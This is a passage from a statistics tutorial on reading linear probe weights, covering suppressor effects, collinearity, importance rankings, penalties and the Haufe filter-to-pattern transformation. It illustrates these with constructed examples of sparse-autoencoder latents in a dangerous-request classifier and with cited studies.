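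Definitions of suppression differ considerably. In *Mapping Statistical Suppression Situations Using Structural Equation Modeling*, Tzelgov and Ben-Simon (2021) use the term when the association between two variables "changes dramatically" once the suppressor is taken into account. In *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?*, Allison (2022) says data analysts commonly call any added variable a suppressor if it makes another variable's coefficient larger. The kidney operation is a suppressor in this sense because adding it raises the weight of stone size from 0.20 to 0.24, but it doesn't meet the collider definition.

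Muniz (2019), in *Statistical Evaluation of Tests for Suppression As a Case of Inconsistent Mediation*, gives two other causal explanations for suppression: confounding that hides part of an effect, and inconsistent mediation, where a cause has a direct effect and an opposite indirect one. Intelligent workers, for example, might make fewer mistakes at a routine task but also get more bored, which leads to mistakes. The lecture notes *Suppressor Effects* give Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor children, as an example of suppression, though most people would call this confounding. The programme helps, but participation correlates negatively with school achievement because participants are poorer than other children.

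The collider account is the most useful of these for reading a probe, because it explains why a negative weight may not be evidence against the label. It requires some idea of which variables influence which, and for SAE latents, the descriptions can supply a hypothesis.

Kim (2019), in *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables*, shows that classical suppressors have the same causal structure as instrumental variables, which influence a supposed cause but are related to the outcome only through it. Yet textbooks on educational measurement recommend including suppressors in a regression, while researchers on causal inference recommend leaving instrumental variables out. According to Kim, the textbooks are right when the goal is prediction, and the researchers are right when it is causal explanation. The textbooks' advice therefore applies to probes, since they are built to predict.

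### Comparing the association with the weight

A practical test begins with two numbers for each feature: its correlation with the label in the probe's training data, and its weight after standardisation. Together they narrow down the possibilities:

| Marginal association | Positive weight | Weight near zero | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | ordinary positive predictor, or reciprocal suppression if the weight exceeds the correlation | redundant feature | negative suppression, confounding or near-duplicates |
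| None | classical suppressor with a positive weight | irrelevant feature, or corrections that cancel | classical suppressor with a negative weight |
| Negative | negative suppression, confounding or near-duplicates, with the signs reversed | redundant feature | ordinary negative predictor, or reciprocal suppression if the weight exceeds the correlation in magnitude |

"None" includes small correlations that could arise by chance. When the true correlation is zero, the correlation measured on n texts has a standard error of about 1/√n, which is 0.07 for 200 texts and 0.01 for 10,000. An L1 penalty can set a useful feature's weight to zero, so the middle column is hard to interpret for probes trained with one.

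A feature's place in the table depends on the data set as well as the feature. If the harmless requests in the training set were about cooking and travel, the biology latent might correlate with danger at 0.4. With the other correlations unchanged, its weight would be +0.16, making it an ordinary positive predictor.

### Refitting and resampling

Two refits help to separate the possibilities that share a cell. One leaves out the suspected partner, to see what weight the feature gets without it. The other leaves out the feature itself, to see how much accuracy it was adding. For the constructed cases, where the partner is always the hazard latent with a correlation of 0.5, the results are:

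| Suspected feature | Weight with partner | Weight without partner | Explained variance with the feature | Explained variance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology latent, classical | −0.47 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Biology latent, negative | −0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Biology latent, reciprocal | −0.78 | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Classroom latent | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Near-duplicate hazard latent | −0.25 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

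The classroom latent keeps its weight, so it provides evidence of its own. The near-duplicate's weight changes sign, as a negative suppressor's does, but leaving the feature out barely affects the classifier's performance. A confounded feature such as the kidney operation would behave like a negative suppressor in both refits, so they don't answer the causal question for that feature.

With many features, leaving out a single partner may not be enough to reveal a suppressor. In the version of the probe with four hazard latents, the biology latent's weight is −0.86. With one of the four removed, the weight is still −0.79, because the biology latent corrects the other three in the same way. It reaches zero only when all four are removed.

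Knowlden used a similar procedure on a survey of mothers of young children. The model predicted the children's physical activity from the mothers' answers. Emotional coping, a mother's confidence that she could help her child adjust to more exercise, had the largest weight in magnitude, −0.48. Its correlation with activity was only 0.09 (not significant), so the weight does not mean that mothers with more of this confidence have less active children. Emotional coping also had correlations of 0.48 and 0.60 with the other two predictors in the final model. When Knowlden removed it, the explained variance fell from 0.22 to 0.14, and the weight of self-efficacy, the mother's confidence that she could get her child to be active, fell from 0.37 to 0.09. No variance inflation factor exceeded 1.8, so near-duplicate predictors did not cause this pattern.

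Knowlden classified emotional coping as a negative suppressor because its correlation with the outcome was positive (0.09). With 206 mothers in the analysis, a correlation that small is hardly distinguishable from zero, so emotional coping could just as well be a classical suppressor. Knowlden also recommends that programmes develop emotional coping before self-efficacy. That doesn't follow, because we can't infer the order in which to teach skills from a suppressor's contribution to a prediction.

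We can also check whether the weight's sign is stable. We resample the training texts with replacement, keeping the sample the same size as the original set, refit the probe, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. With 200 texts, the classical biology latent would have a negative weight in nearly every resample, while the near-duplicate would have a positive weight in about one in six. With 5,000 texts, the near-duplicate's standard error would shrink to about 0.05 and its sign would be stable too. A stable sign therefore rules out chance but not near-duplication, so we still need the accuracy check. If texts come in groups, such as several paraphrases of one request, we should resample whole groups, because otherwise the weights look more stable than they are.

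### A score that turns negative beside its own maximum

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a logistic regression that forecasts whether training a language model further on a data set will increase a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy. One of its four features is a coherence score, a language model's rating of how coherently and deliberately the data push towards that failure, based on a report on the data and a sample of it. Another is the data set's highest coherence score across all the failures.

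These two features, the maximum and the coherence score, correlate at 0.97 and have variance inflation factors of 16. In a classifier fitted to 2,336 training cases, the maximum has a standardised weight of 2.81 and the coherence score has one of −0.79. Read literally, the negative weight means that the odds of deception fall by more than half when the data push one standard deviation more coherently towards deception.

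By itself, the coherence score predicts failures reasonably well. Its AUROC on new cases is 0.717, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the failure gets a higher forecast than one without, and 0.5 is guessing. So the feature has a positive association and a negative weight. Chen and colleagues then refitted the model in several ways:

| Model | AUROC on new cases |
|---|---|
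| All four features | 0.797 |
| Without the coherence score | 0.802 |
| Without the maximum | 0.809 |
| Without either | 0.736 |
| No negative weights allowed | 0.802 |

Disallowing negative weights made the coherence score's weight exactly zero. The two features evidently carry the same useful signal, so either one is enough.

Chen and colleagues call the coherence score both a "textbook suppressor" and a "collinearity artifact". The second description fits better, because a suppressor in the useful sense improves predictions, and the coherence score doesn't improve them on the new models and data sets in the test. Its negative sign in the training data is probably not pure chance, since the p-value is 0.006, or 0.03 after allowing for cases that share a data set.

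The same forecaster contains an example closer to Simpson's paradox. The feature for how often the model shows the failure before the extra training has a weight of −0.19. Across all failures, a higher initial rate goes with a greater risk of an increase, because some failures are both more common and more likely to grow. But within a single failure, the models that got worse tended to start slightly lower. Chen and colleagues attribute this mostly to the scoring, which measures the increase over the initial rate, so models that start high have less room to increase. The weight's p-value rises from 0.003 to 0.09 once they account for shared data sets, so even its sign is uncertain.

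### Three suspected cases in a study of verb phrases

*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* tests whether networks store phrases such as "pick up" as units. The researchers trained probes to recognise the word "up" as a preposition and applied them to verb phrases. They then regressed the probe's score, rather than a label, on how frequent each phrase is and how predictable "up" is after the verb. If networks store common phrases as units, both weights should be negative, because "up" in such phrases should look less like the preposition.

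For Whisper, a speech-recognition model, the researchers also trained probes to recognise "up" inside longer words. In these probes, frequency had a positive weight in the decoder, the part of Whisper that produces the transcript. Frequency and predictability correlate at only 0.31, with a variance inflation factor of 1.10, so near-duplication couldn't explain the positive weight. The researchers checked ten combinations of network and probe against the inequality for a change of sign. Three satisfied it, all in Whisper, and for these they compared frequency's weight alone with its weight when predictability was included.

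In the decoder, frequency had a weight of −0.09 when fitted alone and +0.05 when fitted jointly, and the researchers kept suppression as their explanation. In the encoder, which processes the sound, the same kind of probe gave +0.09 alone and +0.19 jointly, which they interpreted as a real positive effect. For the encoder's probe on the preposition only, neither fit showed a clear effect.

The two encoder cases were false alarms because the inequality predicts a change of sign only if both features correlate with the outcome in the same direction. In the encoder, frequency correlates positively and predictability negatively. The encoder still shows reciprocal suppression by Nickerson and Brown's definitions, because both weights grow in magnitude (frequency from +0.09 to +0.19, predictability from −0.04 to −0.14) and keep their signs. The study doesn't count this as suppression because it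 uses the term only for changes of sign.

Even in the decoder, the evidence for a change of sign is weak. The 95% interval for the weight of frequency includes zero both in the fit without predictability (−0.18 to 0.01) and in the joint fit (−0.11 to 0.22).

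## Why does a ranking by absolute weight mislead?

Researchers who want to know what a probe detects often sort its features by absolute weight and look at the top of the list. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) describe the intuition behind one such method (Dalvi et al., 2019), which is that neurons with larger absolute weights should contain more relevant information. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) applies similar reasoning to SAE latents to find the units behind sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in two of Google's Gemma-2 models. Its probe on latents is less accurate than its probe on raw activations, but the paper still presents the latent probe as better for finding the important units, because a few latents have large weights and the rest have weights near zero.

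A ranking by absolute weight would place the biology latent in the constructed example high, although by itself that latent contains no information about danger. Whether that is a mistake depends on what we want the ranking for.

### Three rankings of the same features

Suppose the probe for dangerous biology has a third latent, x₃, which responds to secrecy, such as questions about how to avoid attention. It correlates with danger at 0.3 and with the other two latents at 0. Its weight is therefore 0.30, the other two weights stay as they were, and the explained variance rises from 0.39 to 0.48. We can then rank the latents in three ways:

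| Latent | Correlation with danger | Absolute weight | Weight × correlation | Explained variance lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Biology | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Secrecy | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The absolute weight is the right number for predicting how the probe would react if we changed one latent by hand.

Multiplying each latent's weight by its correlation with the label splits the explained variance of 0.48 into shares of 0.39, 0 and 0.09. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, attributes this measure to Hoffman and names Pratt as its later advocate. A feature's share depends on its own correlation with the label, so the biology latent, whose correlation is zero, gets none.

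For the last column, we drop a latent, refit the probe and measure how much the explained variance drops. This shows how much the latent adds to what the others already explain. We can also compute this drop without refitting, by dividing the squared standardised weight by the variance inflation factor. For the biology latent, that is 0.47² / 1.56 = 0.14.

This formula explains why the biology latent ranks second both by absolute weight and by loss. Both measures assess a feature with all the others present, and they can order features differently only if the variance inflation factors differ. The product also depends on how the feature by itself relates to the label, which is why the biology latent comes last by that measure. The losses add up to 0.62, which is more than the probe explains in total. The hazard and biology latents explain 0.14 more together than separately, and dropping either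 one removes this gain, so the total includes it twice.

Either ranking can be useful, depending on the purpose. In the example of the blood test whose normal level differs between men and women, a clinic deciding what to record should keep the patient's sex, because the diagnosis gets worse without it. The loss is the better guide for that decision. A researcher looking for signs of the disease should not list sex among them, so the product is the better guide there.

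The product also has a drawback, because it can be negative. If the biology latent correlated with danger at 0.1, its weight would be −0.31 and its product −0.03. A negative share of explained variance makes little sense. Grömping rejects the measure for this reason, and reports that even its current advocates treat negative products as abnormal and want to know the cause before drawing conclusions. For someone reading a probe, however, a negative product is a useful warning that the weight and the marginal association have opposite signs.

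The choice of importance measure doesn't always change the ranking much. Grömping compared a dozen or so measures on data from 182 Swiss provinces, predicting a fertility index from five features. All but one ranked education first, and most ranked army exam results second and infant mortality last, though the sizes of the shares varied widely. The exception depends on the order in which features enter the model. Some of the others average a feature's contribution over all possible orders, which is the idea behind Shapley values. Grömping thinks none of the measures has a convincing theoretical basis.

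### Units and rarely active latents

As the wage model showed, a ranking of raw weights depends on the units. Standardising the features removes that dependence, but ranking by the new weights assumes that one standard deviation is a comparable change for every feature. That is doubtful for SAE latents, many of which are zero on nearly all texts. Suppose a latent has a value of 1 on 1% of texts and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.1, so its value is always either about 0.1 standard deviations below its mean or almost 10 above it, and it never changes by just one standard deviation.

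If this latent has a raw weight of 3, its standardised weight is only 0.3. Another latent, with a value of 1 on half the texts and a raw weight of 1, has a standardised weight of 0.5, so it ranks higher. That order is reasonable if the ranking is meant to explain how scores vary across the data set. But in explaining the score of a single flagged text, the rare latent matters more when it is active, because it adds 3 to the score and the common latent adds at most 1.

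With a penalty, scaling affects the fit as well as the ranking. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, analyse this for features that are either 0 or 1. Consider an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to half the mean squared error. If the features are standardised and uncorrelated and there is no noise, a feature with a true weight of 1 gets the estimate

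1 − λ / √(q(1 − q))

or zero if this is negative, where q is the share of cases in which the feature is 1. With λ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.8 for a feature that is active half the time and zero for one that is active 1% of the time. The two have the same true weight, but the rare one disappears from the list.

Without any scaling, the weights of rare features are underestimated even more. Larsson and Wallin simulated 500 cases with 1,000 binary features, of which 20 had a true weight of 1. The most unbalanced of the 20 had the same value in 99% of cases, and without scaling its estimated weight was consistently zero. With an L1 penalty, dividing each feature by its variance instead of its standard deviation removes the bias but makes the estimates for rare features noisier. With an L2 penalty, dividing by the standard deviation is enough. Latents are not exactly binary, but the bias comes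 from the small variance of rare features, and rarely active latents usually have small variance too.

The choice of scaling can completely change which features rank highest. Larsson and Wallin fitted an L1 model to one of their real data sets, on chemical compounds called triazines, once after standardising the features and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. They tuned the penalty by cross-validation both times. The five features with the largest weights in the standardised fit all had a weight of zero in the other.

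### Near-duplicates share the weight

An informative feature can look unimportant if several others contain the same information. Suppose an SAE represents hazard wording with four latents that are exact copies of each other, instead of one. Least squares has no unique solution then, but even a tiny L2 penalty makes it divide the weight of 0.78 equally:

| Latent | Absolute weight | Weight × correlation | Explained variance lost without it |
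|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.47 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Secrecy | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Each of four hazard copies | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

The order by absolute weight is now the reverse of the order by correlation with danger. Ranking latents by the loss from dropping each one is no better, because the other three copies make up for any one that we drop. Ranking by the product still puts the hazard copies first, but with five copies each would have a product of only 0.08 and would fall behind secrecy. Treating the copies as a group solves this, since dropping all four at once gives a loss of 0.39, the same as dropping the single hazard latent did before.

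The same problem weakens a conclusion in *A Few Bad Neurons*. The weights of the paper's probe on raw activations cluster near zero without large outliers, which the paper takes as evidence that most raw coordinates carry less signal. But weights can also be small because many coordinates carry the same signal and the probe spreads the weight across them. This explanation fits the fact that the probe on raw activations was the more accurate of the two.

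Features that are nearly identical can instead get unstable weights. When scikit-learn's wage model was refitted on 25 overlapping subsets of the data, the weights of age and experience, which are closely related, changed sign between subsets and always had opposite signs. Removing age made the weight of experience much more stable. So two of the top three features in the standardised ranking had weights whose signs depended on which people were in the training set.

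An informative feature can drop out of the ranking even without duplicates. The biology latent drops out when its correlation with danger is 0.3, although the secrecy latent has the same correlation and keeps its weight of 0.30.

### What the missing signs conceal

With signs, the score in the three-latent example is 0.78x₁ − 0.47x₂ + 0.30x₃, which we can rewrite as

s = 0.78(x₁ − 0.6x₂) + 0.30x₃

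So the probe responds to hazard wording in excess of what the topic explains, and to secrecy.

A list sorted by absolute weight would show "hazard wording", "biology" and "secrecy", in that order, without the signs of their weights. The biology latent has a negative weight, so a request with that latent 2 standard deviations above its average and the other two at their averages scores −0.94, well below the score of 0 for a request that is average in every respect. A reader who saw only the list would expect a high score for the first request, because they would naturally think that the probe adds up the three latents and detects secretive requests about hazardous biology.

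Printing the signs corrects this error, but a reader may then take a minus sign as evidence of harmlessness. The list should therefore also give each latent's marginal association with the label.

### Different penalties, different rankings

With standardised features, an L2 penalty of strength λ replaces each variance of 1 in the least-squares equations with 1 + λ. The weights of the hazard and biology latents become

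w₁ = 0.5(1 + λ) / ((1 + λ)² − 0.36)

w₂ = −0.3 / ((1 + λ)² − 0.36)

and their ratio, w₂/w₁, is −0.6 / (1 + λ). Without a penalty, the biology weight is 0.6 times as large as the hazard weight, and as λ grows it shrinks towards nothing by comparison. The secrecy weight is 0.3 / (1 + λ), so the hazard and secrecy weights approach a ratio of 0.5 to 0.3, the ratio of their correlations with danger. A very strong L2 penalty therefore turns the weights into a scaled-down copy of the marginal associations.

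An L1 penalty subtracts from the weights instead of scaling them. As long as all three latents remain in the model, the weights are

w₁ = (0.5 − 1.6λ) / 0.64

w₂ = −(0.3 − 1.6λ) / 0.64

w₃ = 0.3 − λ

The biology weight reaches zero at λ = 0.3 / 1.6, or about 0.19. From there on the hazard weight is 0.5 − λ, so it lasts until λ = 0.5, while the secrecy latent drops out at 0.3. The table compares some penalties. Its last column is the squared correlation between score and label, which equals the explained variance when there is no penalty:

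| Penalty | Hazard weight | Biology weight | Secrecy weight | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| L2, λ = 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| L2, λ = 10 | 0.046 | −0.002 | 0.027 | 0.36 |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 0.53 | −0.22 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| L1, λ = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Every row uses the same data, but the biology latent ranks second in two rows and third in the others. It falls behind the secrecy latent at λ = 0.28 with an L2 penalty and at λ = 0.11 with an L1 penalty.

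The short list of features left by an L1 penalty can still include a suppressor, because the penalty removes features that contribute too little to the prediction, and a suppressor can contribute a lot. In the earlier version of the probe with four hazard latents, which are related but not copies, the biology latent is the suppressor and has a weight of −0.86 without a penalty. An L1 penalty of λ = 0.1 shrinks this to −0.49, while each hazard latent has a weight of only 0.24. The penalty would remove any number of latents that are unrelated to everything else, and the suppressor would still be at the top of the list. It has the largest absolute weight until λ is about 0.19, and its weight reaches zero only at 0.23.

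Haufe and colleagues point out that a sparse filter may extract a signal present in many features, and a filter with many nonzero weights may extract a signal present in only one. A penalty that favors a certain pattern of weights therefore doesn't favor the same pattern in where the signal is, as their simulation with 64 sensors illustrated.

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, show how much the ranking depends on the penalty in real probes. They trained linear probes for grammatical and semantic categories on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, and ranked the 768 neurons of a layer by absolute weight. For parts of speech in BERT, the top neurons under an L1 penalty and under a mixture of L1 and L2 overlapped by up to 64%. Those under a pure L2 penalty overlapped by at most 29% with the top neurons from any other method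 in the comparison. Fan and colleagues suggest that the L2 penalty favours groups of correlated neurons with redundant information.

Fan and colleagues' ranking by difference of means, which involves no probe, agreed best with the other methods overall. That is some evidence in its favour, but as they acknowledge, the methods could agree and still be wrong. Prediction accuracy doesn't establish which ranking is right either. New classifiers trained on only the top 30 neurons reached 95% accuracy with the L2 selection, 93% with L1 and 92% with the difference of means, compared with 81% for 30 random neurons.

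### How often do unrelated features get large weights?

A ranking by absolute weight does still find useful neurons. Antverg and Belinkov tested this ranking on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. In most cases, a classifier did better with the top-ranked neurons than with random ones, and better with random ones than with the bottom-ranked ones. But the useful neurons can include suppressors, which help a classifier when their partners are in the same set.

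Antverg and Belinkov also changed the values of the top-ranked neurons to see whether the model itself used them. They shifted each neuron towards its average for another value of the attribute, for example from singular to plural, and counted how often the model's output word changed only in that attribute. For grammatical number in Spanish at the last layer, this worked for 40% of words with 80 neurons ranked by difference of means, but for only 23% with 150 neurons ranked by absolute weight. For English tense, absolute weights did slightly better but needed more neurons. However, the test favours the difference of means because that difference also determines how far each neuron moves, so a classical suppressor wouldn't move even if the model used it.

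The most direct evidence in defence of weights comes from Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*. They objected that Haufe and colleagues' examples were special cases with a weak signal. To test this, they added a signal to real background activity in known places, so they knew which features should get large weights.

The background came from electrodes implanted in one epilepsy patient, who rested for five minutes with closed eyes. After removing bad channels, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda had 38 left. They divided the recording into trials and randomly assigned these to two imaginary conditions, with 60 usable trials in one and 56 in the other. They then added a smooth pulse of about a second to every trial of the first condition. They varied the number of channels with the pulse from 2 to 38, and the pulse's strength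 from 1 to 8 times the standard deviation of the average background trace.

They then trained two linear classifiers: a support vector machine, which separates the classes by the widest possible gap, and a method that also learns how much to rely on each channel and tends to leave many out. For the support vector machine, they ranked channels by their average absolute weight over time. Channels without any added signal seldom appeared in the top ten. These errors were rarer when the signal was present in many channels, and they disappeared when it was strong. The method that selects channels made fewer of them throughout.

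Part of this result follows from how many channels contain the signal. If 30 of the 38 channels contain it, a random ranking would put only about two of the other 8 in the top ten. If only 2 channels contain it, even a perfect ranking would put at least eight channels without the signal in the top ten. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda note that in real recordings of this kind, typically only 2 to 20% of channels respond to a given condition.

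With discriminant analysis and unlimited data, a stronger signal would multiply every weight by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. But the classifiers here had only 116 trials and 38,038 features, one for each channel at each time point. With so few trials, the penalty on squared weights in a support vector machine probably keeps the weights close to the difference of means, as a large λ does in the constructed example. A strong signal makes that difference stand out from chance variation. A probe trained on many thousands of texts with a light penalty can more easily learn to cancel distractors.

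Most importantly for suppressors, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary the correlation between different channels' background activity, which determines how much a classifier can gain by subtracting one channel from another. In the constructed example, lowering the correlation between the hazard and biology latents from 0.6 to 0.3 would rank the suppressor last by absolute weight. So the study shows that large weights on unrelated features are not inevitable, but it does not establish how common they are among SAE latents, many of which may be closely correlated because they share a topic.

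Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda admit it is hard to know which of their simulated situations a real data set resembles. They suggest combining several measures, including a separate test of each channel. Those tests also produced errors when the signal was strong, flagging some channels that had none, apparently because the correction for multiple testing was too lenient.

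## How can one find the features that carry the signal?

We can find the features that carry a classifier's signal by predicting each feature from its score. This reverses the classifier's calculation, in which the weights turn features into a score, and shows which features rise or fall with the score. In the constructed probe for dangerous biology, the biology latent gets a coefficient of zero because it has no covariance with the score.

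### From filter to pattern

The weight vector is a filter, which extracts the signal from the features. Haufe and colleagues pair it with a pattern, a vector a that describes how the extracted signal appears in the features:

x = a · s + ε

Here x is the vector of features and s is the score, both measured from their averages, and ε is the part of x that the score doesn't explain. Each entry of a is the average change in one feature when the score rises by one unit. A positive entry means that the feature rises with the score, and a negative entry means that it falls as the score rises.

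To obtain the pattern for a given filter, we fit each feature to the score by least squares. The best slope for feature j is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, s) / Var(s)

The score is itself a weighted sum of the features, so its covariance with feature j is the sum of that feature's covariances with all the features, each multiplied by its weight. For all features at once,

a = Σₓw / Var(s)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix over both classes together. This is the Haufe transformation. Any other slope would leave a remainder that still correlates with the score, so each filter has exactly one pattern. For a classifier with several scores, the formula becomes A = ΣₓWΣₛ⁻¹, where the columns of W are the filters and Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the scores. The inverse separates scores that correlate with one another.

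With a single score, dividing by Var(s) only changes the scale, so the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the score, and we can compute it without building the covariance matrix. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, used this shortcut on the connections between 400 brain regions. For each of 40 training sets, the study computed the covariance of every connection with the predicted scores, and then averaged the results.

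### Two worked examples

In the two-feature example with weights (1, 2), the class averages are 3 units apart on x₁, which adds 2.25 to that feature's variance when we pool the classes. The pooled covariance matrix is [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15], and multiplying it by the weights gives

Σₓw = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0)

The score also has a variance of 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0), and the suppressor's entry is zero.

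For the three-latent probe, the covariances with the score are 0.5, 0 and 0.3, and the score's variance is 0.48:

| Latent | Weight | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| Biology | −0.47 | 0 |
| Secrecy | 0.30 | 0.62 |

Ranking latents by their pattern entries also avoids two other problems with ranking them by weight. If the SAE has four identical hazard latents, each gets a weight of only 0.20, but the score stays the same, so each copy has the full pattern entry of 1.04. If the biology latent has a correlation of 0.3 with danger, as the secrecy latent does, its weight is zero and the secrecy latent's is 0.30, but both have a pattern entry of 0.88.

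### When the pattern is just the difference of means

For unpenalised least squares, there is an even easier way to get the pattern. The fitted weights satisfy

Σₓw = Cov(x, y)

where y is the label. If y is 1 for a share q of the cases and 0 for the rest, then Cov(x, y) = q(1 − q)(μ₊ − μ₋). The left side is the pattern up to scale, and the right side is the difference of means up to scale, so the two vectors point in the same direction. The same holds for linear discriminant analysis. In the (1, 2) example, both vectors are proportional to (1, 0).

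We can therefore find the pattern of such a classifier by comparing averages one feature at a time, without looking at the classifier. Haufe and colleagues conclude that combining features by least squares improves the prediction but doesn't reveal more about where the signal is than testing each feature separately.

With logistic regression or a penalty, the pattern and the difference of means are no longer exactly proportional, though they can be very close. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compares them for 150 penalised logistic probes on two language models. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other.

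A strong penalty can separate them further. The table shows the patterns of the three-latent probe under the penalties considered earlier, scaled so that the hazard latent's entry is always 1:

| Penalty | Biology weight | Hazard pattern | Biology pattern | Secrecy pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.47 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| L2, λ = 0.5 | −0.16 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| L2, λ = 10 | −0.002 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
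| L1, λ = 0.1 | −0.22 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| L1, λ = 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

As the penalty shrinks the biology latent's weight, more of the biology in the hazard latent's reading stays in the score, so the biology latent's pattern entry grows. Its difference of means is still zero, because that depends only on the labels. The pattern therefore describes the score a classifier produces, while the difference of means describes the classes. If they disagree about a feature, the score reflects something other than the label or misses part of what distinguishes the classes.

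The filter and the pattern are proportional if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, since multiplying by Σₓ then only rescales the weights. Standardising the features equalises their variances but leaves them correlated. Whitening also removes the correlations, but each whitened feature is a mixture of the original ones, so it no longer corresponds to a single named feature.

### How well the pattern recovers a known signal

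Haufe and colleagues tested the transformation in their simulation with a grid of 64 sensors, where they knew which sensors carried the signal. The signal appears in the upper left and lower left corners of the grid, with opposite signs, and the distractor appears in the upper left and upper right. The signal is the label, coded as −1 or 1, plus random noise. Each of the 100 data sets has 1,000 samples, and each sample is a mix of 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise, which has random correlations across sensors that differ between data sets.

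To score a method, they correlated its 64 numbers with the true pattern of the signal:

| Method | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Each sensor's correlation with the label | 0.87 |
| Each sensor's covariance with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Patterns from any of the three classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |

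The three sets of weights looked quite different, but their patterns were almost the same. The patterns also varied much less than the weights from one data set to the next, because a filter has to be fitted to the noise, which was different each time.

The transformation did no better than the plain covariance with the label, which requires no classifier. Its advantage is that it describes a particular classifier's score and needs only features and scores, so we can also apply it to unlabelled texts.

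Covariance with the label did better than correlation because signal and distractor overlap in the upper left corner. The signal is as strong there as in the lower left, but the distractor adds so much variance that the correlation drops. Covariance measures how much signal a feature contains, whereas correlation also falls as the rest of the feature's variance grows. Neither is always preferable. Haufe and colleagues point out that a very strong artefact with a slight chance relation to the label can have a larger covariance than a weak but genuine signal, in which case correlation is safer. Standardising the features before computing the pattern has the same effect as choosing correlation. For SAE latents, standardising raises the pattern entries of rarely active latents, whose small variance otherwise keeps their covariances small.

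The simulation suited the method because the data followed the linear model that the transformation assumes, the signal and the distractor were independent, and there were plenty of samples for 64 features. Real recordings are a harder test, although their true patterns are unknown. Haufe and colleagues recorded five minutes of brain activity from one relaxed person with closed eyes, using 59 electrodes on the scalp, and extracted five components of the alpha rhythm (about ten cycles a second). Activity from a single small source in the brain spreads to the scalp smoothly and predictably. The best-fitting single source reproduced the five patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the filters with only 0.27 to 0.56, so the patterns at least look like something a brain could produce.

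### Features that the classifier never reads

The pattern can also highlight a feature that has zero weight in the classifier. The slope formula contains only the feature and the score, so two classifiers with the same scores have the same pattern, even if their weights differ. If a probe used only one of the four identical hazard latents, its pattern would still have an entry of 1.04 for all four.

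Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this with brain scans in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*. They trained two linear models to predict age from the scans of 2,600 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. They forced one model's weights to zero outside a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain, and the other's to zero outside one hemisphere. Each model's average error was within 6% of that of a model that used the whole brain. The two models' patterns looked very similar, with large values in regions where one or both models had zero weights.

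Mauri and colleagues conclude that the transformation "can be highly misleading" and shouldn't be used to explain how a model predicts. They are right about that use, because ageing affects many parts of the brain at once, so a good estimate of age correlates with all of them, whichever part it is computed from. But Haufe and colleagues define the pattern as a description of where the signal appears, and the objection doesn't apply to that use, because the regions outside the box do change with age. The weights already show which features the classifier uses.

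Mauri and colleagues prefer to start from the pattern. Their method fits each point of the scan to the person's true age, estimates how the remaining noise correlates across the brain, and computes the weights from the two:

w = C⁻¹a

where C is the covariance matrix of the noise. This is the formula for linear discriminant analysis with a simplified covariance matrix, which makes it workable for scans with far more points than people. It produces a map to interpret and a separate map for prediction, both from the same model.

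### Confounding and small samples

The pattern includes everything that varies with the score in the data, for whatever reason. Suppose the dangerous requests in a training set came from an online forum and the harmless ones from textbooks. A latent for informal writing would correlate with the label, and with the score of any good probe, so it would have a large entry in the pattern. Comparing averages would also pick out this latent. Haufe and colleagues note that data analysis can't show whether two processes occur together naturally or only because of the experiment's design.

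If we know the confounder, we can include it when we fit the features. In the example, we would predict each latent from both the score and the source of the request, provided that the sources overlap enough in their scores. Mauri and colleagues similarly add known confounders to the model that predicts the scan. They warn that an unobserved confounder would bias the pattern, since its effect on the features would look like an effect of the variable of interest.

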